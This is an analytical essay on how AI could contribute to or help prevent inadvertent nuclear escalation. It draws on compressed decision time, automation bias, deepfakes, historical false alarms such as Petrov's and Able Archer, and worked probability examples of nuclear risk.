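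Armed forces often adopt offensive doctrines, planning to win quickly by destroying the enemy's air defences and command posts, and these attacks can unintentionally threaten nuclear forces. AI makes such plans more practical. Chinese analysts worry, for instance, that an American anti-ship missile that finds its own targets could leave Chinese commanders less time to respond. Johnson adds that officers with a strong influence on nuclear policy may favour aggressive plans more for their own organisation's sake than for the country's safety.

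All three causes existed long before AI, and Johnson's argument that AI makes them worse is mostly inference. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how the new disinformation methods would work in a nuclear crisis.

### Less time to decide

AI doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, which can be 30 minutes. It is more likely to speed up the conventional fighting beforehand, by finding targets and coordinating attacks more quickly. Horowitz notes that a government may then fear losing so fast that it has no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. That fear could push it towards launching on warning or letting field commanders fire without further orders.

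People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and less on slow, deliberate reasoning, or System 2. SIPRI expects this to matter most in states that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. A state that stores its warheads separately from its missiles has a built-in delay, though its rival might mistake fitting them for preparation to attack.

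Faster software can also leave people less time to check each result. If 50 reviewers, on duty around the clock, have a day to check 1,000 proposed targets, they can spend 72 minutes on each. If software proposes 5,000 targets and all must be checked by the same deadline, they have about 14 minutes for each. Similar time pressure may have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. According to a Bloomberg investigation described in Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, American planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets, relied too heavily on an AI targeting system and had outdated intelligence about the site.

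Horowitz points out that faster warning can also give a leader more time to decide. If B has 11 minutes and its staff need three to assess an alarm, its leader has eight. Cutting the assessment to one minute would give the leader ten. He also notes that nuclear states have long planned for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Both replies are reasonable, but the first holds only if the leader gets the minutes the software saves. Commanders in a conventional war may use the time to attack more targets instead.

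### Wrong answers and misplaced trust

A machine-learning system can give an answer without an explanation its user can follow. SIPRI adds that the answer's layout and wording can push a reader towards a conclusion, and that people may overestimate a system they can talk to in ordinary language. It also distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Software can solve a puzzle, such as where a missile will land, from physical data. Whether a rival intends to fire is a mystery, because software can only infer intentions from actions.

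In spring 2026 a chatbot's false answer reached a US military operation in progress before anyone stopped it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, citing CNN's reporting, recounts that an analyst at a US special operations command asked the chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on both public and secret intelligence and answered that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", but that is one anonymous person's judgement, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying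 or which chatbot the analyst had used.

Automation bias makes this kind of mistake harder to catch. It can cause people to miss something because the machine has not flagged it, or to follow the machine's advice despite good contrary evidence from other sources. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting the system, which had identified them as enemies. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American attack. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine.

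Even modest overtrust in a warning system could lead a leader to launch. Suppose B's leader thinks there is a 0.1% chance of attack tonight, and the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then means about a 50% chance of attack. If the leader wrongly believes that the system gives half as many false alarms as it does, he will calculate a 66% chance instead, which would exceed a strike threshold of 60%.

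Horowitz gives several reasons to expect better behaviour. Armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly, and leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation. Tired or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, so software could reduce the total number of errors. This argument is persuasive for a warning system that engineers spend years testing for one task. It is less persuasive for a general chatbot that an analyst can consult on any subject, because nobody can test it in advance on every question that might matter.

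### Attacks on shared systems

In a conventional war, a state may have ordinary military reasons to attack equipment that its enemy also needs for nuclear deterrence. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and their warnings can activate missile defences. An enemy might want to blind the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, but this would also remove part of America's warning of a nuclear attack. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles. An attack on one might therefore destroy nuclear weapons by accident, and an enemy that saw one being prepared could not easily tell which kind of missile it carried.

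AI could lead to more attacks on systems that support both nuclear and conventional forces by making such attacks more likely to work. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system of this kind. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Cyber operations are especially easy to misread because the access a spy needs to copy a network's messages may also be enough to shut the network down. A state that finds an intruder in its command network may have no way of knowing whether the intruder means to spy on the network or disable it.

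Johnson thinks a war between the United States and China would be particularly dangerous in this respect. American forces tend to target command systems, China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces, and both favour using cyberweapons early. An American attack meant only to stop conventional missiles could cut China's leaders off from some of their nuclear ones. The leaders might then feel pressure to use their remaining missiles before losing them too.

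Russia's war in Ukraine is evidence that an attack on shared systems need not bring a nuclear response. Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drone attacks among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used them. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had much less reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack than if the United States had carried them out.

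Targeting software could also prevent some of these mistakes by warning planners when a proposed target has a nuclear role. That would have helped in the invented crisis if A had known what B's radars were for. But B might keep this secret, because A could use a list of the radars B needs most to choose which ones to destroy before a nuclear attack.

### Forged and excessive information

Forgers can now fake a video of a president declaring war without a film studio. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher warns that a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording, could convince a leader that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Deepfakes of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents already exist. She also fears that an AI intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about a rival's mobilisation.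 Johnson adds that a third party could spread false reports of a nuclear explosion or of missiles leaving their base.

A large volume of material can do harm even if it deceives nobody. Suppose B's intelligence office can check 100 reports an hour and normally receives 100. During the crisis it receives 1,000, most of them produced by AI. If it picks reports at random, it has only a 10% chance of checking the one about a fuel depot fire in time to explain the satellite alarm. Software could sort the reports, but the office would then depend on it to flag the depot fire as important.

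False information can also pressure leaders through the public. After an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, the Chinese government censored social media to contain calls for war with the Philippines. Johnson argues that disinformation campaigns could make it harder for a leader to back down, especially one who treats social media as a reliable measure of public opinion. A leader might know that a video was fake and still fear looking weak to millions of people who believed it.

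A forgery alone seems unlikely to start a nuclear war. A fake video produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no radar echo, and governments can check it against secret sources. A careful leader would treat it as weak evidence. If such a video were 1.2 times as likely to appear before a real attack as at other times, it would raise the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 0.1% to only 0.12%. But a leader who expects forgeries may also ignore a rival's genuine message that no attack is coming.

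### Misreading a rival's idea of deterrence

Two governments can both say they want deterrence and mean different things by it. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, contrasts Western ideas with the Russian concept of "strategic deterrence", which entered Russia's official military doctrine in 2010. Western writers often describe deterrence as a threat that prevents an attack. The Russian concept covers continuous efforts to influence an opponent in peace and war, by military and other means, and can include using force. Zatsepina also describes Russian strategy as relying on ambiguity, pressure and escalation early in a conflict.

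Suppose B follows a doctrine of this kind and fires a conventional missile into empty sea near A's fleet to frighten A into stopping. B's officers consider this deterrence. But A's software has learned from A's own doctrine, in which deterrence ends when the shooting starts, so it labels the launch as the opening of a larger attack. The software has not malfunctioned, and A's officers may have no reason to question it. If they respond by attacking more of B's missiles, they will widen a war that B was trying to limit.

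Training software on the rival's past behaviour would not necessarily solve this. Russian strategists have a tradition of "reflexive control", or feeding an opponent information that will lead it to make the decision they want. Software trained on past Russian signals would therefore learn partly from signals that Russia designed to mislead.

The training data also has gaps. Zatsepina notes that states keep many nuclear close calls secret, so software trained on the public record might give biased advice without any sign of what was missing. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Launchers that leave their garrisons in peacetime are nearly always on exercises. In a crisis they may be hiding or preparing to fire, and A's software will have been trained on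 few examples of launchers hiding and none of launchers preparing to fire.

Human analysts misread rivals too, and AI might help them do better. Zatsepina discusses proposals to use it to explore a wider range of scenarios, clarify a rival's red lines, train leaders for crises and check compliance with arms treaties. But she argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed rules and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have, and concludes that more AI would not bring more stability under current conditions. Her objection is strong for a shared system that checks treaty compliance, but much weaker for tools that a state can use alone. For example, A could ask its analysts or its software to interpret B's missile launch using B's doctrine as well as its own, without needing B's trust. Zatsepina presents her argument as conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in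 nuclear decisions.

### How people respond to very large losses

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin argue that current AI could help start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. One blind spot is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings about deaths tend not to grow in proportion to the number killed. Slovic and Lin's earlier paper, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), opens with a quotation from someone who would risk his life to help one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead.

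Numbing could affect a decision to strike in two opposite ways. If it makes a leader weigh losses by their square roots, the strike threshold rises from 60% to 77%, as it did for the leader who gambled on peace. But it also gives more relative weight to the smaller losses he is already suffering, so those losses push him further towards striking. Suppose B expects to lose 15 in the conventional war even without a nuclear exchange. Its threshold then falls by seven points, from 60% to 53%, if its leader weighs losses in proportion, and by 14 points, from 77% to 63%, if he weighs them by their square roots. In this invented example, the numbed leader's threshold is still the higher of the two.

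Decision-support software might strengthen this numbing effect by presenting millions of deaths as one figure among many in a ranked list of options. It might also make a leader more careful, for example by listing the evidence against an attack before showing any options. Military planners gave leaders casualty estimates long before AI, so numbing can occur without it. But AI can supply more figures, faster, which leaves people less time to think about what they mean.

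### How small changes can combine

Each of these effects might look harmless on its own. In the same invented warning system as before, B's leader starts with a 0.1% suspicion of attack and a strike threshold of 60%. A forged video raises the suspicion to 0.12%. Separately, faster conventional attacks leave B expecting to lose 15 without a nuclear war, which lowers the threshold to 53%.

| What has changed | Chance of attack after an alarm | Strike threshold | B's best choice |
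|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% | Wait |
| False information | 54% | 60% | Wait |
| Conventional losses | 50% | 53% | Wait |
| Both | 54% | 53% | Strike |

Neither the video nor the conventional losses alone would change B's decision, but together they lead B to launch. A researcher who studied them separately would therefore conclude that neither affected the decision. The two are also likely to occur together in practice, because a sudden, successful attack gives B more to lose by waiting and makes rumours of a nuclear strike easier to believe.

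This result depends on B already being close to its threshold for launching. If B's leader had initially put the chance of attack at 0.01%, the alarm would have raised the estimate to only 9%, and it would have taken much larger changes to make B launch. If the alarm had raised the estimate to 91%, B would have launched without either change. Nobody knows how often real governments come close enough to their thresholds for small effects to matter.

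A good safeguard could outweigh both changes. If B still had an independent, equally accurate radar and it detected nothing, the chance of attack would fall from 54% to about 1%. In the invented crisis, A had already removed this safeguard by bombing the radars.

### How AI could make warning safer

Some uses of AI are meant to prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. This last use is especially promising because technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms.

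Missing data is also less of a problem for these tasks, because software can learn from records of missile tests and sensor faults. It can therefore become good at recognising a missile or a broken sensor but remain poor at judging why someone launched. Agahi makes a similar distinction and wants AI to support human judgement instead of replacing it.

Reducing false alarms can lead to more mistaken launches, because leaders are more likely to act on alarms they find believable. Over 100,000 nights, each with a 0.1% chance of attack, the invented warning system would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Any given alarm would have about a 50% chance of being correct, so a leader with a 60% threshold for launching would wait every time. If better software halved the false alarms, that chance would rise to 66%, and the same leader would launch after every alarm, including about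 50 false ones. The leader could avoid this by using the time saved to look for independent confirmation.

Confirmation from a second sensor has to be independent of the first. If one AI program processes the data from both kinds of sensor that the United States requires, a single error could make both appear to detect an attack. Two independent alarms would raise an initial 0.1% chance of attack to about 99.9%. If the same software fault always triggered both alarms, the second would add nothing, and the chance would be about 50%, the same as after one alarm. AI could make warning much safer, but designers would need to keep at least one check outside the shared software.

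### Trusting AI too much or too little

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience with a technology. At first they may expect too much of it, and this is when automation bias is most dangerous. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, a preference that probably hurt their army's performance. Eventually, users may reach what he calls calibration, when their trust matches how well the technology works.

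Trusting AI too little can also cause a nuclear mistake. Suppose a satellite alarm in a severe crisis means a 91% chance of attack, and an accurate AI check then finds no missiles. A leader who knew how accurate the check was would lower the estimate to about 9%. A leader who wrongly believed it missed half of all real attacks would lower the estimate only to 83% and might still launch. Still, Horowitz thinks a little distrust could help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

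AI progress may be most dangerous at a moderate pace, when systems are impressive enough for governments to deploy but still have serious faults. If progress is slow, armed forces will probably decide that the systems are not ready, and if it is fast, the systems may become reliable before accidents happen. It may also be harder to learn how far to trust AI than it was with rifles. Soldiers could learn from thousands of shots, but no one can learn from repeated nuclear attacks, and an officer who knows one model's weaknesses may soon have to work with another.

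Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will be cautious about using AI in their nuclear systems. They already have a reliable way to retaliate, so they have little reason to accept a faster but less reliable one. He thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Authoritarian leaders may also want it because it could reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey an order to launch.

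The prediction is plausible, but AI surveillance could destroy the confidence it depends on. States that are cautious about nuclear systems also may not be cautious elsewhere. The United States has one of the most secure nuclear arsenals in the world, yet in January 2026 its defence secretary ordered the department to become "AI-first". American officials have been most careful with the nuclear command system, but the false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst using a chatbot for intelligence work outside that system.

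## The historical record and the estimates drawn from it

Governments used computers to warn of nuclear attack decades before machine learning, and some of those warnings were false. During Cold War crises, people also misread military exercises, lost contact with submarines and flew aircraft off course. None of these incidents led to nuclear war. Historians can often establish what people believed, what was true and who prevented escalation. Judging how likely war was is much harder, and estimates of today's risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

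### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, while several of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. They badly underestimated the Soviet force on the island, which numbered about 42,000. They also did not know it already had dozens of short-range nuclear warheads it could have used against an invasion.

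The most dangerous day was probably 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace through a navigation error, and the American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. In the Atlantic, US destroyers dropped practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo the Americans didn't know about. According to one crew member, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other witnesses dispute parts of this story.

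American safeguards also weakened during the crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's research on Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force rushed new missiles onto alert. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authorisation.

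Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the lost U-2. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders had time to make a deal, but later evidence showed that much had happened without their knowledge. Many analysts had previously believed that the two kept events under close control.

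### False alarms and a lost airliner

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed training data into the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings the following June. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in the United States between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

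The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said that the screen had shown only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a surprise attack, and that he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently set off the alarm.

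Bayes' rule can express Petrov's reasoning in numbers. Suppose the alarm alone implied a 50% chance of attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing so few lowers the chance of attack to about 2%. The size of the supposed attack was therefore useful evidence before radar could confirm or rule it out.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Miles (2020) draws almost the opposite lesson in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. The General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement straight away, which Miles takes as a sign that its officers did not seriously expect an attack. This is a good reason to doubt that the Soviet command was eager to fire, but nobody knows what it would have done if Petrov had reported the attack as real.

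Soviet forces had made a mistake three weeks earlier, on 1 September, when they shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of KGB foreign intelligence privately told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Soviet side had been convinced the plane was spying. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, held an emergency meeting the day after the shootdown, and in November it decided not to shoot down foreign aircraft that strayed in this way again.

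The last well-known case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian defences before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Specialists disagree about whether Yeltsin ever came close to a real decision on whether to launch. Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good, and the same radar track might have looked more threatening in 1983.

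### The RYaN programme

Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack (CIA, 1997). Their programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". According to the CIA study, the fear behind the alert was closer to genuine, although some observers dismissed the alert as propaganda. The most senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. They worried that accurate new American missiles could destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and that a planned missile defence could stop the rest.

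The KGB planned to watch for changes in routine that might precede a war. Miles lists several, including full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums closing to move their exhibits and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer would help analysts combine these signs quickly enough to detect preparations for an attack.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a more alarming program, a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. It was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a preemptive attack might be justified, though an attack for that reason would be closer to a preventive one. According to the report's figures, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model used more than 40,000 weighted pieces of data, which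 over 200 KGB employees kept up to date.

Miles disputes how much this program mattered in 1983, because he found in Eastern European archives that RYaN was still a research project then. The intelligence services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German officials that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought the project a waste of time. Miles's evidence is strong because it includes internal documents that the American investigators had not seen. But the KGB had already told some foreign posts to look for signs of attack, and their reports could alarm people in Moscow whether or not the computer worked.

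Those reports were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that foreign posts had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Suppose each kind of warning sign appears in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 30% of other weeks. Each independent sign should then triple the odds of an attack, so five of them would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 20%. But if officers report so many doubtful signs that each kind also turns up in 90% of ordinary weeks, the reports don't help predict an attack, and the probability should stay at 0.1%. A program that still tripled the odds for each sign would estimate 20% only because of the KGB's reporting rule.

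Apparent warning signs can also have innocent causes. In late October 1983, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London. The bases were reacting to a bombing that had killed American marines in Beirut, and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

### How close Able Archer came to war

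From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany, and NATO's limited nuclear strikes failed to stop them. NATO held a similar exercise every year, but this one came just before the United States was due to deploy new missiles in Europe.

Parts of the Soviet armed forces went on alert, including aircraft in East Germany and Poland. American records released in 2021 indicate that one Soviet air commander ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, cites a Soviet officer who recalled that his nuclear forces went on combat alert while two top Soviet commanders monitored the exercise. It also says there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

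Gordievsky later claimed that he had concluded from a KGB telegram on 8 or 9 November that Moscow feared a real attack. The Advisory Board found his reports credible when combined with other evidence. Its members believed that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

Miles thinks they were wrong about the danger. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the scenario and treated the exercise as routine. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real launch order. The Politburo had met urgently over the airliner, but it discussed other matters at its next two meetings. The alert also ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a frightened government would have had most reason to continue it. No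 one has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

This case has some gaps. Many Soviet files are still closed, and retired officers may not want to admit that they were afraid. One Soviet marshal could not remember Able Archer but thought the larger NATO exercises just before it were the most dangerous, so asking about Able Archer by name may have missed some of the fear. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) points out that Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO, has supplied evidence for both sides. He reported at the time that NATO was not preparing for war, but said in 2015 that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that a real strike was coming.

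Miles has the better evidence about the top Soviet leadership, and the claim that it nearly ordered a preemptive strike has little support. The danger at lower levels of command is harder to dismiss. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but advised against raising the real American alert level, explaining that there was "insufficient evidence" to justify it (War on the Rocks, 2021). If he had recommended a matching alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real American preparations in the middle of an exercise about nuclear war. Perroots later came to believe that war had been close, but he was persuaded by Gordievsky's account and had learned nothing new about what Soviet forces did.

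The Advisory Board concluded that the officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It wanted analysts to consider the consequences of wrongly rejecting an explanation, as well as which explanation was most likely. Suppose analysts had seen only a 15% chance that Soviet fear was genuine. If taking precautions means a loss of 1 and ignoring genuine fear means an average loss of 100, the precautions are still worthwhile, because they avoid an expected loss of 15. The Board's advice is useful even if Miles is right about Able Archer.

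### The Perimeter system

Soviet leaders also worried that an attack might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, sometimes called the "Dead Hand". In most accounts that Horowitz cites, the system would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. The comparable American system also sends launch orders automatically, but only after a person activates it.

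Specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If officers in a bunker had to approve the last step, they could have stopped a false alarm, as Petrov did. If the system needed no approval, an accident that looked like an attack and also cut communications with Moscow could have led to a launch.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who was sure that Soviet forces would retaliate even if he were killed had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. However, the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack on the leadership.

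### Whether great wars begin by accident

In most of these cases, someone still had a choice after something had gone wrong. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that this was also true in 1914. According to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), he thought that Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and let events take their course. He did not claim that Germany or any other power was determined to fight. In his words, there had been "only an abdication of control". He warned that talk of impersonal forces lets politicians escape responsibility, when the prospect of being held responsible may make them more careful.

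Other scholars, including Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen, have disputed Trachtenberg's reading. But if he is right, the Cold War cannot easily replace 1914 as an example of inadvertent war, because none of its accidents led to a war between the superpowers.

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott make the related argument that an accident doesn't trigger retaliation automatically, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. They think the danger comes from how people react under stress, whether they keep their self-control and whether they can control their subordinates. Kennedy's restraint over the U-2 fits this argument well. Aboard the submarine B-59, the choice had passed from two heads of government to a few exhausted men. Joshua Rovner, commenting on their work, raised the possibility that threats based on the risk of losing control neither win concessions nor cause escalation.

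Trachtenberg's argument is persuasive against the idea that mobilisation or alerts can drag governments into war without anyone choosing it, but chance can still play a large part. Whether a crisis leads to war may depend on who is on duty, what that person has heard and how tired he is. If one officer in 20 would have reported Petrov's alarm as real, the Soviet leadership faced a 5% chance of receiving that report, even though each officer would have chosen deliberately.

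### Fighting hard to keep a war short

Governments that fear losing control don't always respond with restraint. In 1956 Soviet troops intervened in the Hungarian uprising on a limited scale, then began to pull back from Budapest. On 4 November they returned in much greater strength and crushed most of the armed resistance within about a week. In August 2019 India revoked the autonomy of its part of Kashmir, which Pakistan also claims. It sent in tens of thousands of extra troops and cut off telephone and internet services.

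Schram thinks that both governments may have acted so forcefully because they wanted to avoid the nuclear risks of a long conflict. He argues that theories predicting restraint can explain the Kargil War, in which India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, but not these two cases.

But both actions have simpler explanations. A government facing a revolt usually wants to end it quickly, with or without nuclear weapons. In Hungary, the United States had also indicated that it did not intend to intervene, so Soviet leaders had less reason to fear a wider war. The cases are consistent with Schram's theory, but stronger evidence would be records showing that leaders chose a larger force because they feared a smaller one would leave more time for nuclear escalation.

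### What decades without nuclear war can show

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. They have gone about 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been the same every year, that record would be consistent with very different levels of annual risk.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 50 |
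|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3% | 10% | 78% |

The record makes a constant risk above about 4% a year unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about smaller risks. A yearly risk of 0.1% is only about twice as likely to produce 77 years of peace as a risk of 1%, yet the next 50 years would be eight times as dangerous at 1%.

Near misses help us estimate the risk of nuclear war only if we know how likely each one was to lead to it. Suppose historians agree on ten since 1949. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the average risk was about 1.3% a year. If each had a chance of one in 1,000, the risk was about 0.013% a year. The world would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so we cannot tell from its survival which figure is right. A near miss can also be a sign of safety,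 since it may show that the safeguards worked.

Survivorship makes the risk harder to estimate, because a large enough war might leave nobody to record it. Suppose 1,000 worlds begin in 1949, half with a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war and half with a 0.1% risk, and any such war leaves nobody to record it. By 2026, about 231 worlds from the first group and 463 from the second have avoided war. Historians in all of them find the same record of no nuclear war. Those who count their survival as evidence put the chance that they live in a higher-risk world at one in three. Others argue that they could never have observed anything else, and keep their estimate at one in two. The difficulty is much smaller for a limited nuclear exchange, which would leave many people to record it.

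The surviving documents are also a biased sample. East German intelligence officers shredded many files in 1989 but kept ones that made them look competent or peaceful. Much more is publicly known about American false alarms than about Chinese or Pakistani ones, which may make the United States look unusually accident-prone. Former spies have reason to exaggerate a danger they helped reveal, and governments have reason to hide mistakes. Miles notes that so few cases are known that a new interpretation of one can change our understanding of the whole record.

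### Estimating the risk in parts

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident with a fault tree, which breaks the accident into the smaller failures needed to cause it. In 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, made a simple estimate of this kind for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted about three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He then assumed a 10–50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this use would lead to full-scale nuclear war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war from such a crisis of between 0.02% and 0.5%.

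Hellman's method makes the assumptions easy to see and challenge, but most of the 25-fold range comes from two judgements that can barely be tested against history. Estimates based on false alarms have the same problem. The American count averages 144 a year. If 1% occur during a severe crisis, 1% of those survive every technical check, and a leader responds to 5% of those by launching, the yearly risk is about 0.07%. If the right figure for each of these three guesses is twice as high, the risk is eight times as high.

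The parts may also affect one another. In a severe crisis, staff may rush their checks, and a leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe an alarm. Averages from quiet years would then make the risk look too low.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can consider evidence that does not fit into a formula. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) argues that estimating the probability of specified events can help governments understand and manage escalation. Estimating these probabilities is a more modest aim than predicting whether a particular crisis will end in nuclear war.

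In autumn 2022, as Ukrainian forces drove back the Russian army, parts of the US government saw a heightened risk of Russian nuclear use (Kühn, *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, 2025). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says the CIA put the chance at 50%. Accounts differ on whether this figure applied to the situation at the time or only if Russian lines collapsed.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but that doesn't prove the 50% estimate wrong. Someone who had said 5% would have given non-use a 95% chance, compared with 50% for this forecaster, so the outcome favors the lower estimate by only about two to one. The forecast may also have helped prevent nuclear use. American officials encouraged China and India to oppose any nuclear use, and both governments did so in October 2022. If that influenced Russia, the risk could have been high before they spoke and low afterwards.

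Russian threats were too common to be much use as a warning. Perkovich (2026) cites a count of 135 between February 2022 and December 2024, or about one every eight days. Some commentators concluded that Russia was bluffing, while others feared that too little caution could lead to nuclear war. Perkovich describes similar confusion about the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

Policymakers need to know how large a risk is as well as what would change it. The forecasting site Metaculus gives the example of a possible Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. Someone who puts the chance of a Russian nuclear response at 0.01% could reasonably support the operation, but a 10% chance would be a strong reason for restraint. An adviser who says only that a decision would double the risk could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%.

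Open Nuclear Network (2024) published a survey of nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. A typical participant spent nine hours on the questions.

| Group | Median forecast before 2045 | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
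| Nuclear experts | 5% | 0.26% |
| US public | 10% | 0.53% |

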